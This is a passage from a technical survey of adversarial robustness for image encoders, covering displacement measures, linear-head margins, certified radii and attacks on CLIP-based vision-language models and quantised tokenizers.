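If the clean encodings are at 0 and 10 and attacks can move each by 6, the first can reach 6 and the second can reach 4. The encodings can pass each other, so attacks can move both to the same position between 4 and 6, where no head could tell them apart. If attacks can move each encoding by only 4, a gap remains. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also divide the difference between the two distances by the distance between the clean encodings, which gives −0.2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. They call this the adversarial margin, though unlike a classifier's margin, it involves no decision boundary. In more than one dimension, the encodings can pass each other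 without meeting, so the inequality suggests overlap but doesn't prove it.

Nobody can compute the worst-case inputs exactly, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimate them with PGD. Their results therefore depend on how strong the attack is, as robust accuracy does.

### What the label-free measures found

Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked 1,000 photographs with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.05 and 0.10, about three and six times the common budget of 4/255. They compared seven ResNet-50 encoders, one trained with labels and six without. After five iterations at the larger budget, the median displacement was at the 11th percentile of clean distances for PixPro and the 92nd for AMDIM. After 50 iterations, it was at the 99.9th percentile for all seven encoders. Each iteration changed a pixel value by only 0.001, so the gap after five iterations reflects how quickly the attack progressed and is weak evidence of what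 an attacker could achieve with more iterations.

The breakaway risks were nevertheless all below 0.5%. The two results are compatible if the attacks push encodings out of the region where clean encodings lie. Suppose the clean encodings of two inputs are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), and an attack moves the first to (0, 10). It has moved ten times the distance between the two clean encodings, but it is still slightly nearer to its starting point (10) than to the other input's encoding (10.05). The breakaway risk can also be small when the original is almost never the nearest neighbour. A risk of 0.12%, the figure for the encoder trained with labels, would mean that 1,200 images in a collection of a million were nearer than the original. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0.1% or less for all seven encoders.

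The choice of distance also affected the results. For a version of MAE tested separately, ten iterations at the larger budget moved the median encoding by more than the distance separating 99.9% of clean pairs, yet the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked encodings was still 0.94. In targeted attacks on MAE, five iterations closed less than 20% of the ℓ2 distance to the target, but the cosine similarity to the target was already 0.99. This would be expected if MAE's encodings all point in nearly the same direction, which is the problem that centring corrects.

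To test the measures against an actual head, Petrov and Kwiatkowska fitted a linear classifier to each encoder's clean outputs. They then moved the encodings of cat pictures towards those of dog pictures, and the reverse, without using the classifier. An impersonation succeeded if it fooled the classifier. The table gives the success rates after 50 iterations, including those for two encoders that they had trained further on attacked images.

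| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Successful impersonations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 0.120% | 92.5% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 0.190% | 39.6% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 34.3% | 91.0% |
| SimCLR | 0.039% | 45.6% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 0.146% | 40.7% | 80.6% |
| MOCO with altered training examples | 0.211% | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| MOCOv2 | 0.254% | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| MOCOv2, further trained on attacks | 0.000% | 0.0% | 71.9% |
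| MOCOv3 | 0.230% | 62.8% | 90.2% |
| MOCOv3, further trained on attacks | 0.285% | 4.4% | 95.4% |

Neither risk predicts the impersonation rate in the last column. Among the seven ResNet-50 encoders, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk and the highest impersonation rate, while MOCOv2 had one of the highest overlap risks and the lowest impersonation rate. Further training removed all measured overlap from MOCOv2 but reduced its impersonation rate by less than five percentage points. It cut MOCOv3's overlap from 62.8% to 4.4%, but impersonations became more frequent. The tests may explain part of the mismatch, because Petrov and Kwiatkowska estimated overlap with only ten iterations and on different photographs.

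The measures agreed better with certified accuracy, the share of images for which a statistical guarantee rules out a change of label within a given ℓ2 distance. Further training raised certified accuracy for both MOCO versions and tripled it for MOCOv2 at a radius of 0.935. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call for measures that better predict how robust later tasks will be.

Displacement is only loosely related to accuracy, even within a single encoder. Pulfer and colleagues attacked each of the 12 layers of a small DINOv2 image encoder in turn, holding the image distortion constant. At the final layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of the class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. Attacks on two different layers both left a similarity of 0.5, but classification accuracy was 64.5% for one and 82.4% for the other. Attacking the eleventh layer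 reduced the similarity to about 0 and accuracy to 6.2%. Attacking the twelfth reduced the similarity further, to −0.8, but accuracy was no lower, at 7.5%.

### How displacement grows from layer to layer

Normalised distances can also be used to follow an attack through a network. In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 and recorded its activations at ten points, from the input to the final label. They used three end-to-end attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method and an iterative version of it, both with a budget of 3/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change just large enough to cause a wrong label. At each point they divided the ℓ2 and cosine distances by their averages over all 42.9 million pairs of correctly classified test images.

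With both distances and all three attacks, the average displacement grew with depth, except that it fell between the 512 values entering the last layer and the ten class scores leaving it. The iterative attack produced the smoothest rise. The Carlini–Wagner attack moved the intermediate activations least, and its displacement jumped only when the network turned its class probabilities into a single label. An attack can therefore change every label in the test while leaving most of the network's activations fairly close to their clean values.

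Average normalised ℓ2 distances were higher than cosine distances everywhere except at the final label. Steinberg and Munro suggest that this is because cosine distance ignores changes in length and stays small when the direction changes only slightly. For vectors of equal length, cosine distance grows with the square of ℓ2 distance, so a displacement of 10% of the typical ℓ2 distance corresponds to about 1% of the typical cosine distance. Encodings in the early layers therefore appear to move less in a plot of cosine distance than in a plot of ℓ2 distance.

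The experiment covers only successful attacks, which guarantees a large displacement at the end. As with CaffeNet, the effects of depth and layer size can't be separated, because the activations shrink from 65,536 values near the input to 512 before the last layer.

### Choosing a distance for attacks on CLIP and similar encoders

In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three distances as objectives for attacking CLIP's image encoder. They then gave the attacked images to LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses this encoder. The attack did not use the language model. The table shows the model's scores at two budgets for image captions, visual questions and POPE, a test of whether the model reports objects that are not there. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. The scores on clean images were 115.5, 74.5 and 84.5, respectively.

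| Distance in the objective | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 | POPE, 2/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| KL divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 60.5 |
| Cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

Cosine distance was strongest in five of the six columns, often by a wide margin. KL divergence did more damage on questions at 4/255, although Mei and colleagues describe cosine distance as consistently best. They argue that an ℓ2 attack may concentrate its effect on a few coordinates that the next layer hardly uses, while a cosine attack changes the direction of the whole encoding. The ℓ2 search may also have worked poorly, since doubling its budget made the attack slightly weaker on POPE.

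The choice of which vectors to move mattered about as much as the choice of distance measure. LLaVA reads the patch tokens, one vector for each small square of the image. When Mei and colleagues used cosine distance on these tokens, the caption score at 2/255 was 10.8, compared with 43.6 when they used it on the class token.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, got nearly the opposite result with a targeted attack. They trained a network to alter each image so that its encoding would match that of one chosen image, then counted how often a classifier gave the altered image the chosen image's label. On six small encoders trained without CLIP's text data, the version using ℓ2 distance succeeded at least 99.9% of the time when the classifier had been fitted to CIFAR-10. The version using cosine distance succeeded every time on three of the encoders, 11%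 of the time on one and never on the other two. With a second dataset, the cosine version's success rate again ranged from 0% to 100%, although on one encoder it was higher than the ℓ2 version's, at 100% compared with 73%. Lei and colleagues used ℓ2 distance in their main attack, which also worked on CLIP, but they compared the two distances only on the smaller encoders.

The goals of the two attacks explain some of the disagreement. An attacker who pushes an encoding away can waste effort on making it longer, which raises the ℓ2 distance but may not affect the head. An attacker who pulls an encoding towards a target must also match the target's length, which cosine distance ignores. The training objective of Lei and colleagues may also have contributed. It combines the distance between encodings, weighted by 2, with a penalty for changing the image. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, while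 ℓ2 distance has no upper limit, so at the same weight the cosine version may have put too little emphasis on the encoding.

Researchers who train encoders to withstand attacks must also choose a distance. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy differed only slightly between cosine similarity and KL divergence as a training loss, and chose cosine similarity partly because its values are bounded. *KoALA* (2025) tested seven combinations of cosine similarity, KL divergence and ℓ0 distance, which counts the coordinates that have changed. On a ResNet-18 trained for CIFAR-10, every combination that included cosine similarity gave markedly lower robustness than those without it.

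## When a moved encoding changes the label

The label a head assigns changes only when the encoding crosses a decision boundary, a surface where two classes have equal scores. Displacement measures how far the encoding has moved, but not whether it has moved towards a boundary. This helps explain why displacement predicted accuracy so poorly in the experiments of Petrov and Kwiatkowska and of Pulfer and colleagues. For a linear head, a short calculation gives the exact relation between displacement and the change in label.

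### The margin of a linear head

Take a head that computes a score s(z) = w·z + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. If an attack moves the encoding by η, the new score is

s(z + η) = s(z) + w·η

The last term equals ‖w‖ ‖η‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between η and w and both norms are ℓ2. It can therefore change the score by at most ‖w‖ ‖η‖, and the label survives every displacement for which

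‖η‖ < |s(z)| / ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the margin, the straight-line distance from the encoding to the boundary. The label changes when the part of η that runs along w points towards the boundary and is longer than the margin. The rest of η is at right angles to w and doesn't affect the score, however long it is. In an encoding of 4,096 numbers, 4,095 dimensions are at right angles to w.

### A two-dimensional example

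Suppose the encoder multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 8 and leaves the second unchanged, so E(x) = (8x₁, x₂). The input is (0, 0.5), its encoding is also (0, 0.5), and the attacker can change the input by at most 1 in ℓ2 norm. A change of (δ₁, δ₂) to the input moves the encoding by √(64δ₁² + δ₂²). The largest possible move is 8, which the attacker achieves by changing only the first coordinate, by 1 in either direction.

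This encoder can feed two different heads. The one-coordinate head uses z₂ as its score and has a margin of 0.5. The sum head uses z₁ + z₂ and has a margin of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Both classify the clean input as positive.

| Change to the input | Attacked encoding | Displacement | Score of the one-coordinate head | Score of the sum head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (8, 0.5) | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
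| (−1, 0) | (−8, 0.5) | 8 | 0.5 | −7.5 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The one-coordinate head can keep its label under the largest displacement the budget allows, which is 16 times its margin, yet lose it under a displacement of 1. For the sum head, a displacement of 8 flips the label with one sign and increases confidence in the original label with the other. Both moves have the same length, so maximising ℓ2 distance doesn't favour either. A PGD search ends on the side where it randomly started, so an attacker without access to the head has an even chance of flipping the label.

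Maximizing cosine distance gives a different attack on the same encoder. The distance reaches its maximum of 2 when the encoding points the opposite way, as when (0, 0.5) becomes (0, −0.5). This flips the label of both heads, and of any other linear head without a constant term, because reversing the encoding reverses the sign of the score. If the head has a constant term, the label may not flip. For example, the score z₂ + 1 is positive for both (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5).

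### What an encoding attack says about robust accuracy

A large displacement is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error. To cause an error, the displacement must exceed the margin, which may be a small fraction of the largest displacement the budget allows.

As with other attacks, accuracy under an encoding attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, but a better search may not bring the limit closer to the true value. In the example, the search can find the exact maximum of its objective and the one-coordinate head still classifies the input correctly, although a change well within the budget would make it misclassify the input. Restarting from new random points does not help against this head, because both maxima leave the score at 0.5, but it does help against the sum head if the attacker can check the answers.

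Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call an attack's loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations of published defences had used losses without this property, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. Displacement is not a consistent loss for causing wrong labels, so someone who has the head and wants to know the system's robust accuracy also needs an end-to-end attack.

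An end-to-end attack chooses its direction by the label, and its effect can be measured in the network's intermediate features. Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, attacked a digit classifier and gave each attacked image the label of its nearest clean neighbour in feature space. That label was right for 69% of attacked images at the fourth layer and 23% at the thirteenth, compared with at least 95% of clean images at every layer tested. The attack had moved the features towards examples of the wrong classes. The changes to the images were very visible, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so the percentages are weak evidence about the effect of small changes.

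### Several classes

With more than two classes, a linear head computes a score sₖ(z) = wₖ·z + bₖ for each class k. The lead of the predicted class y over a rival j is itself a linear score with weights wᵧ − wⱼ, so the two-class argument applies to each rival in turn. The label survives if

‖η‖ < minⱼ (sᵧ(z) − sⱼ(z)) / ‖wᵧ − wⱼ‖

With ten classes, at most nine dimensions of the encoding affect which class has the highest score.

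In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this bound and tested it on two encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images. They fitted linear heads for three new datasets, used an attack to estimate the largest displacement for each test image, and compared this with the margin.

| Encoder's training data | Head's dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images with displacement below the margin |
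|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image whose displacement stayed below the margin kept its label, as the theorem guarantees, and so did many with larger displacements. In the first row, at least two thirds of the robust images had a displacement beyond the margin, so the direction of the move protected them. The measured displacements come from an attack and may be too small, so the last column is an estimate and not a certified result.

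Nern and colleagues also proved that the average rise in the loss under attack is at most the average displacement times a factor that grows with the head's weights. The measured rise was only about 2% to 8% of this bound. Penalising large weights in the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 encoder reduced the rise from 0.74 to 0.46 without changing the encoder. The smaller rise does not show that fewer labels changed. Halving all of a head's weights and constants halves both the scores and ‖wᵧ − wⱼ‖, so the loss changes but every margin stays the same.

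### Lipschitz heads and encoders

Many heads are not linear, but a similar bound holds if the scores cannot change too quickly. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L·r. Let the head's vector of scores have the constant Lₕ. The label then survives if

‖η‖ < (sᵧ(z) − maxⱼ sⱼ(z)) / (√2 · Lₕ)

where j runs over the other classes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general form of this result for whole classifiers. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts. If the score vector moves by r, each can change by r/√2, and the gap between them shrinks by √2·r.

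The same idea limits how far an attacker can move the encoding. If the encoder has the constant L_E, then

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ L_E · ε

so no change to the input smaller than the margin divided by L_E can alter the label. A radius within which the label provably cannot change is called a certified radius.

For a linear encoder, L_E is the spectral norm of its matrix, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. In the example this is 8. The one-coordinate head, which ignores the stretched coordinate, therefore has a certified radius of 0.5/8, or 0.0625, an eighth of the 0.5 change an attacker needs. The sum head, which uses that coordinate, has a certified radius of 0.044, only about 30% below the 0.062 an attacker needs.

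Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid bound for a deep network, but it assumes that each layer stretches most in the direction that the earlier layers stretched most. Brau and colleagues describe the result as overly pessimistic for ordinary networks. They also show why a large lead in the scores does not by itself guarantee that the label is robust. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2 that vanished within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

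Some encoders have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that the output of an attention layer can change arbitrarily fast because the weights it applies to the input depend on that input. Attention is the main component of transformers, which CLIP uses for its larger image encoders. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A quantiser has no finite Lipschitz constant either, because its output jumps at the boundary between two cells. The bound on displacement therefore holds only for the encoding before quantisation.

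Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is at least the certified accuracy at radius ε and at most the accuracy under the strongest attack tried at that budget.

### Fixing the direction with a target

A targeted encoding attack moves the input's encoding toward the guide's, so the direction is known. If the guide's encoding has a margin m, every encoding closer to it than m gets the guide's label. In the example, a guide at (0, −0.5) again has margins of 0.5 and 0.35. Changing the input by (0, −0.8) moves the encoding to (0, −0.3), which is 0.2 from the guide's, so both heads output "negative". The encodings therefore need not match exactly, which would explain why the attack of Sabour and colleagues usually produced the guide's label even though some distance remained between them.

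In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used this method to break a generative classifier, a complicated defence published a year earlier. For each class, the defence draws random vectors, uses them to reconstruct the input and the label, and sums four terms into a score. A separate detector rejects images with unusual class probabilities. Standard attacks had failed to reduce the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, even with perturbations of 25/255, about three times the usual limit.

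The CIFAR-10 version of the defence worked on features Φ(x) that part of a trained VGG image classifier extracted from the image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ignored everything after the VGG layers. They picked a clean image x_g from another class and minimised ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_g)‖² with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack succeeded every time. It also fooled the detector, because the class probabilities that the detector checks depend on the same features. An earlier, more complicated attack on the defence's decoded class scores had succeeded 99% of the time.

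The result depended on an encoder not trained to resist attacks. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that matching even the logits of an image from another class is hard on adversarially trained models.

Another defence uses a head that assigns an encoding z to the class whose fixed vector μₖ is nearest. An earlier attack using cross-entropy left 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Pulling the encoding directly towards each μₖ in turn left less than 0.5%. This attack is end-to-end because it needs the head's vectors. Picking the nearest vector is equivalent to using a linear head, because ‖z − μₖ‖² expands to ‖z‖² − 2μₖ·z + ‖μₖ‖² and ‖z‖² is the same for every class.

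### REaaS

The margin lives in the space of encodings, whereas the attacker's budget limits changes to the input. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, built a system that converts one into the other when different parties hold the encoder and the head. A cloud provider runs the encoder, and a client sends images, receives encodings and trains its own head. The client cannot certify the whole system because it does not have the encoder's weights. It can certify its head alone, which gives a radius R_F within which the encoding may move without changing the label. The client then sends the image and R_F to the provider, which returns a radius R for the input:

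R = the largest r such that ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ < R_F for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r

Computing this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so the provider finds a safe value by binary search:

1. Start with a range for r from 0 to 10 and take its midpoint.
2. Use CROWN, a method that encloses each output of a network between two linear functions, to find how far each coordinate of the encoding could rise or fall within distance r of x.
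3. Square the larger of the two changes for each coordinate, add up the squares and take the root. The displacement cannot exceed this number.
4. If the number is below R_F, continue with the upper half of the range, otherwise with the lower half. Stop when the range is no wider than 0.001 and return its lower end.

This bound applies to a single image, so it can be much tighter than a Lipschitz constant for all inputs, but it still does not account for direction. In the example, the coordinates can change by 8r and r, and step 3 gives √65·r, or 8.06r, slightly more than the true maximum of 8r. For the one-coordinate head, R_F is 0.5 and the search returns about 0.062, although the head is safe up to 0.5. The provider receives only R_F, so it cannot know that the head does not use the stretched coordinate.

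To get larger radii, Qu and colleagues trained the encoder with a penalty on the product of its layers' spectral norms. The table shows average certified radii for clients that used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise many times and takes the most common label. In the second column, the client adds the noise to the image and certifies the whole system without REaaS. In the others, it adds the noise to the encoding and uses REaaS to convert the radius. RoCL is an encoder trained on attacked images.

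| Dataset | Whole system, ordinary encoder | REaaS, ordinary encoder | REaaS, RoCL encoder | REaaS, encoder with spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.171 |
| SVHN | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.275 |
| STL-10 | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.143 |

REaaS needed two queries per test image instead of 100,000 and cut the provider's computing time from about 73 seconds to one. Qu and colleagues also report that it gives larger radii than smoothing the whole system, but that comparison changes the encoder as well as the method. When both methods used the same ordinary encoder, converting the radius gave at most about a tenth of the radius from smoothing the whole system. The larger radii come from the spectral penalty, so a provider can't get them by adding REaaS to an existing encoder.

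The certified radii are small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image, an ℓ2 change of 0.275 alters each value by about 1.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A certified radius can be small because the bound is loose, so RoCL is not necessarily easy to attack despite its low figures.

### Later certificates

Researchers have since built much larger networks with known Lipschitz constants. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weight matrices orthogonal during training, so each one preserves the length of every vector and the product of their Lipschitz constants stays at 1. The researchers scaled this design to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 1. This method can't certify an existing encoder, because the whole network has to follow the design from the start.

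Such certificates also depend on correct software. A common method of computing a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a published certifier classified 98.42% of the MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

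Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify existing encoders, including transformers, without a Lipschitz constant for the encoder itself. They replace the encoding by its average over many noisy copies of the image and prove a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the clean encoding and the smoothed encoding of the attacked image:

similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

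Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and S is (1 + c)/2, where c is the average similarity between the clean encoding and those of the noisy copies. The limit holds as long as Φ⁻¹(S) exceeds ε/σ. If c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, an attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 cannot push the similarity below about 0.75.

Xia and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the label by using heads that measure the cosine similarity between the encoding and one vector per class. For vectors of length 1, the margin formula for linear heads gives the sine of the angle between the encoding and the boundary. The label stays the same as long as the encoding turns by less than that angle.

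One experiment tested CLIP on 50 ImageNet classes with σ = 0.5, using a denoiser in front of the encoder and a small correcting network behind it. At a budget of 0.5, the method guaranteed a similarity above 0.5 for 37.2% of the images but a correct label for 72.6%. Smoothing the whole classifier guaranteed a correct label for a similar share, 73.3%. Without the two added networks, certified accuracy at a budget of 1 fell from 50.0% to 6.6%.

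Xia and colleagues also attacked the protected system's encodings, using APGD to minimise cosine similarity. At an ℓ2 budget of 16, the similarity stayed above 0.5 for only 0.6% of the images, so nearly every encoding had turned by 60 degrees or more. Yet accuracy under the same kind of attack was 86.2%, almost the same as the 86.8% at a budget of 0.5. The encodings moved a long way but mostly did not cross the decision boundaries, so a useless gradient does not explain the high accuracy. The attack was not designed to change the label, and an end-to-end attack with the same budget might bring accuracy much lower.

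The same encoder gave far weaker guarantees when the task was to find an image's caption. At a budget of 0.5, Xia and colleagues could certify the top result for only 3.6% of the images. Many captions in the collection have similar meanings, so their encodings lie close together and the margins between them are small.

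## Attacks on quantised codes

Quantisation adds a second set of boundaries between the encoder and the label. If an attack moves the encoding without changing any tokens, the input to a head that uses the tokens does not change. If tokens do change, the attack must still move the encoding past the head's margin, as it would without a quantiser.

### Codebook cells

If the codebook is the set of integers, the cell of entry 0 runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and the cell of entry 1 from 0.5 to 1.5. Moving a value from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its token from 0 to 1, but moving it from 0.49 to −0.49, which is 49 times as far, leaves the token at 0.

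Displacement before quantisation is ‖z′ − z‖, and displacement after it is ‖Q(z′) − Q(z)‖.

| Clean value | Attacked value | Displacement before quantisation | Displacement after quantisation | Token flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.98 | 0 | No |
| 0.49 | 5.30 | 4.81 | 5 | Yes |

Rounding shifts a value by at most 0.5, so the displacements of a single value before and after rounding differ by at most 1. A difference of 1 is large relative to a move shorter than a quantisation cell but small relative to a move across many cells.

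Some working tokenizers round to integers. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen et al., 2023) reduces each vector to a few coordinates, typically fewer than ten, then squeezes each coordinate into a fixed range and rounds it. With L levels for each of d coordinates, there are Lᵈ possible tokens, so three levels and three coordinates give 27. The token changes when any coordinate crosses a rounding threshold.

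With five levels, one version of the squeezing step computes 2·tanh(z) before rounding. This turns a raw value of 1 into 1.52 and a raw value of 10 into 2.00, and both round to 2. The outermost cells cover an unbounded range of raw values, so an attack that measures displacement before the squeeze can use its budget on changes that leave the head's input the same.

In vector quantisation, training decides where the entries lie, and the cells have irregular shapes and sizes. The edge between the cells of entries eₐ and e_b lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. For an encoding z in the cell of eₐ, the distance to that edge is

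(‖z − e_b‖² − ‖z − eₐ‖²) / (2‖eₐ − e_b‖)

The distance from z to the nearest boundary between its codebook entry and another is how far z can move in any direction without changing the token. For z = 0.49 and the entries 0 and 1, the boundary is at 0.5 and the distance is (0.51² − 0.49²)/2 = 0.01.

*Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* proposed adding discrete tokens to the input of an image classifier, partly because such tokens are invariant under small perturbations. This holds for an encoding well inside its cell, but an image has many tokens, and some of their encodings are likely to lie near an edge. If a small change has a 1% chance of flipping each of 128 tokens, independently, the chance that none flips is only 28%. *StableToken* (2025) describes the same weakness in speech tokenizers.

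### Token flip rate

If kᵢ(x) is the index at position i and there are T positions, then

flip rate = (number of positions i with kᵢ(x + δ) ≠ kᵢ(x)) / T

*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) recorded this rate alongside displacement before quantisation. For speech, *StableToken* uses the unit edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one token sequence into the other.

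The flip rate doesn't measure how far a token has moved, so a change to a neighbouring entry counts as much as a change to the most distant one. The rate also depends on what counts as a token. UniTok, an image tokenizer, uses eight codebooks of 4,096 entries each, so every position in the image has eight indices. If each index independently has a 25% chance of changing, 90% of positions contain at least one change. The same attack then has a flip rate of 25% or 90%, depending on whether the researcher counts indices or positions.

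In audio codecs, a small change to the input can change the tokens without changing what the decoder receives. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) describes codecs that quantise in several stages, each encoding the error left by the previous one. Suppose the first stage rounds to whole numbers and the second rounds the remaining error to tenths. The value 0.49 becomes 0 plus 0.5, while 0.51 becomes 1 minus 0.5. Both tokens differ, but the decoder receives 0.5 in either case.

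Random noise gives a high baseline for judging an attack's flip rate. Loughzali and colleagues added random noise to X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, then gave the noisy images to LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model. The noise flipped 28% of tokens at a budget of 2/255, 55% at 4/255 and 75% at 8/255. The model still correctly answered at least 98% of the questions about scan type and body region that it had answered correctly on clean images.

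Speech tokens are also sensitive to noise. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked speech by lowering the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked encodings before quantisation. The attack changed 99.88% of one tokenizer's tokens, while Gaussian noise of the same energy changed 56.12%. The search for the attack used that tokenizer as one of its targets, so the 99.88% figure is a white-box result.

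### Maximising displacement before quantisation

An attacker who wants to change tokens could try to optimise the indices directly. Bhagwatkar and colleagues rejected this approach because the indices carry little or no meaning of their own and the resulting problem is not differentiable. Entry 17 of a learned codebook need not resemble entry 18 more than entry 4,000. They attack the vectors that the encoder produces just before quantisation:

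maximise Σᵢ ‖zᵢ(x + δ) − zᵢ(x)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker runs the encoder once on the clean image and stores the vectors zᵢ(x). APGD then searches for the δ that moves the vectors furthest from those stored values. The tokenizer quantises the attacked image only after the search has finished, so the search needs neither the codebook nor an approximate gradient for the quantiser.

This objective measures the sum of the squared distances the vectors move, not the number of tokens that flip. If ten vectors each move by 3, the sum is 90. If one vector moves by 10 and the other nine stay where they are, the sum is 100. The second outcome therefore scores higher in the search, even if it flips one token and the first flips ten.

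An attacker who has the codebook can target the edges of the quantisation cells. Loughzali and colleagues pushed each vector towards the nearest edge of its cell and then past it, which flips the token. They note that once the tokens have flipped, this objective rewards only displacement. As a controlled test of flips against displacement, they also ran a version that stops rewarding movement after a flip.

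### Four versions of the objective

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested whether it is better to measure the vectors before or after quantisation. They varied this separately for the clean and the attacked image, which gave four objectives. They ran 100 steps of APGD with each objective on FuseLIP-S and FuseLIP-B, two models that encode images and text together. Both represent an image as 128 tokens from the TiTok tokenizer, whose codebook has 8,192 entries. At 13 bits per token, an image takes up 1,664 bits.

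The table gives robust accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attacked vectors | Clean vectors | FuseLIP-S, 2/255 | FuseLIP-S, 4/255 | FuseLIP-S, 8/255 | FuseLIP-B, 2/255 | FuseLIP-B, 4/255 | FuseLIP-B, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | Before | 70.7% | 37.8% | 16.1% | 70.5% | 37.6% | 20.1% |
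| Before quantisation | After | 70.6% | 39.7% | 17.0% | 71.1% | 42.1% | 21.0% |
| After quantisation | Before | 76.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 78.6% | 46.9% | 22.0% |
| After quantisation | After | 76.1% | 50.2% | 21.7% | 77.2% | 49.0% | 22.2% |

Measuring both the clean and attacked vectors before quantisation gave the strongest attack in five of the six columns. Most of the difference came from quantising the attacked vectors, which raised accuracy by about six to eight points at a budget of 2/255. Quantising only the clean vectors changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points at any budget.

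Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the result to how APGD uses the objective. They apply the straight-through estimator wherever the attacked vectors are quantised, so the gradient passes through the quantiser unchanged. The clean vectors are constants and contribute no derivative. On their account, all four objectives give the same gradient information and differ only in value.

APGD uses the measured displacement to choose which image to return, when to halve the step size and where to restart. Suppose the clean value is 0 and a step moves the attacked value from 0.6 to 1.4. The displacement more than doubles before quantisation but stays at 1 afterwards, because 0.6 and 1.4 both round to 1. If APGD uses the displacement measured after quantisation, it keeps the earlier, weaker image and counts the step as a failure. Enough of these failures make it halve the step size too soon. With 128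 vectors, the total displacement seldom stays exactly constant, but quantisation still makes the ranking of candidate images coarser.

The claim about equal gradients is exact for the quantiser step but not for the objective as a whole. The gradient of a squared distance is twice the difference between the two vectors, and that difference changes with quantisation. Take a clean value of 0.2 and an attacked value of 0.45, both of which round to 0:

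- With both measured before quantisation, the difference is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, and the search pushes the attacked value further up.
- With only the attacked value quantised, the difference is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the search pushes it back down.
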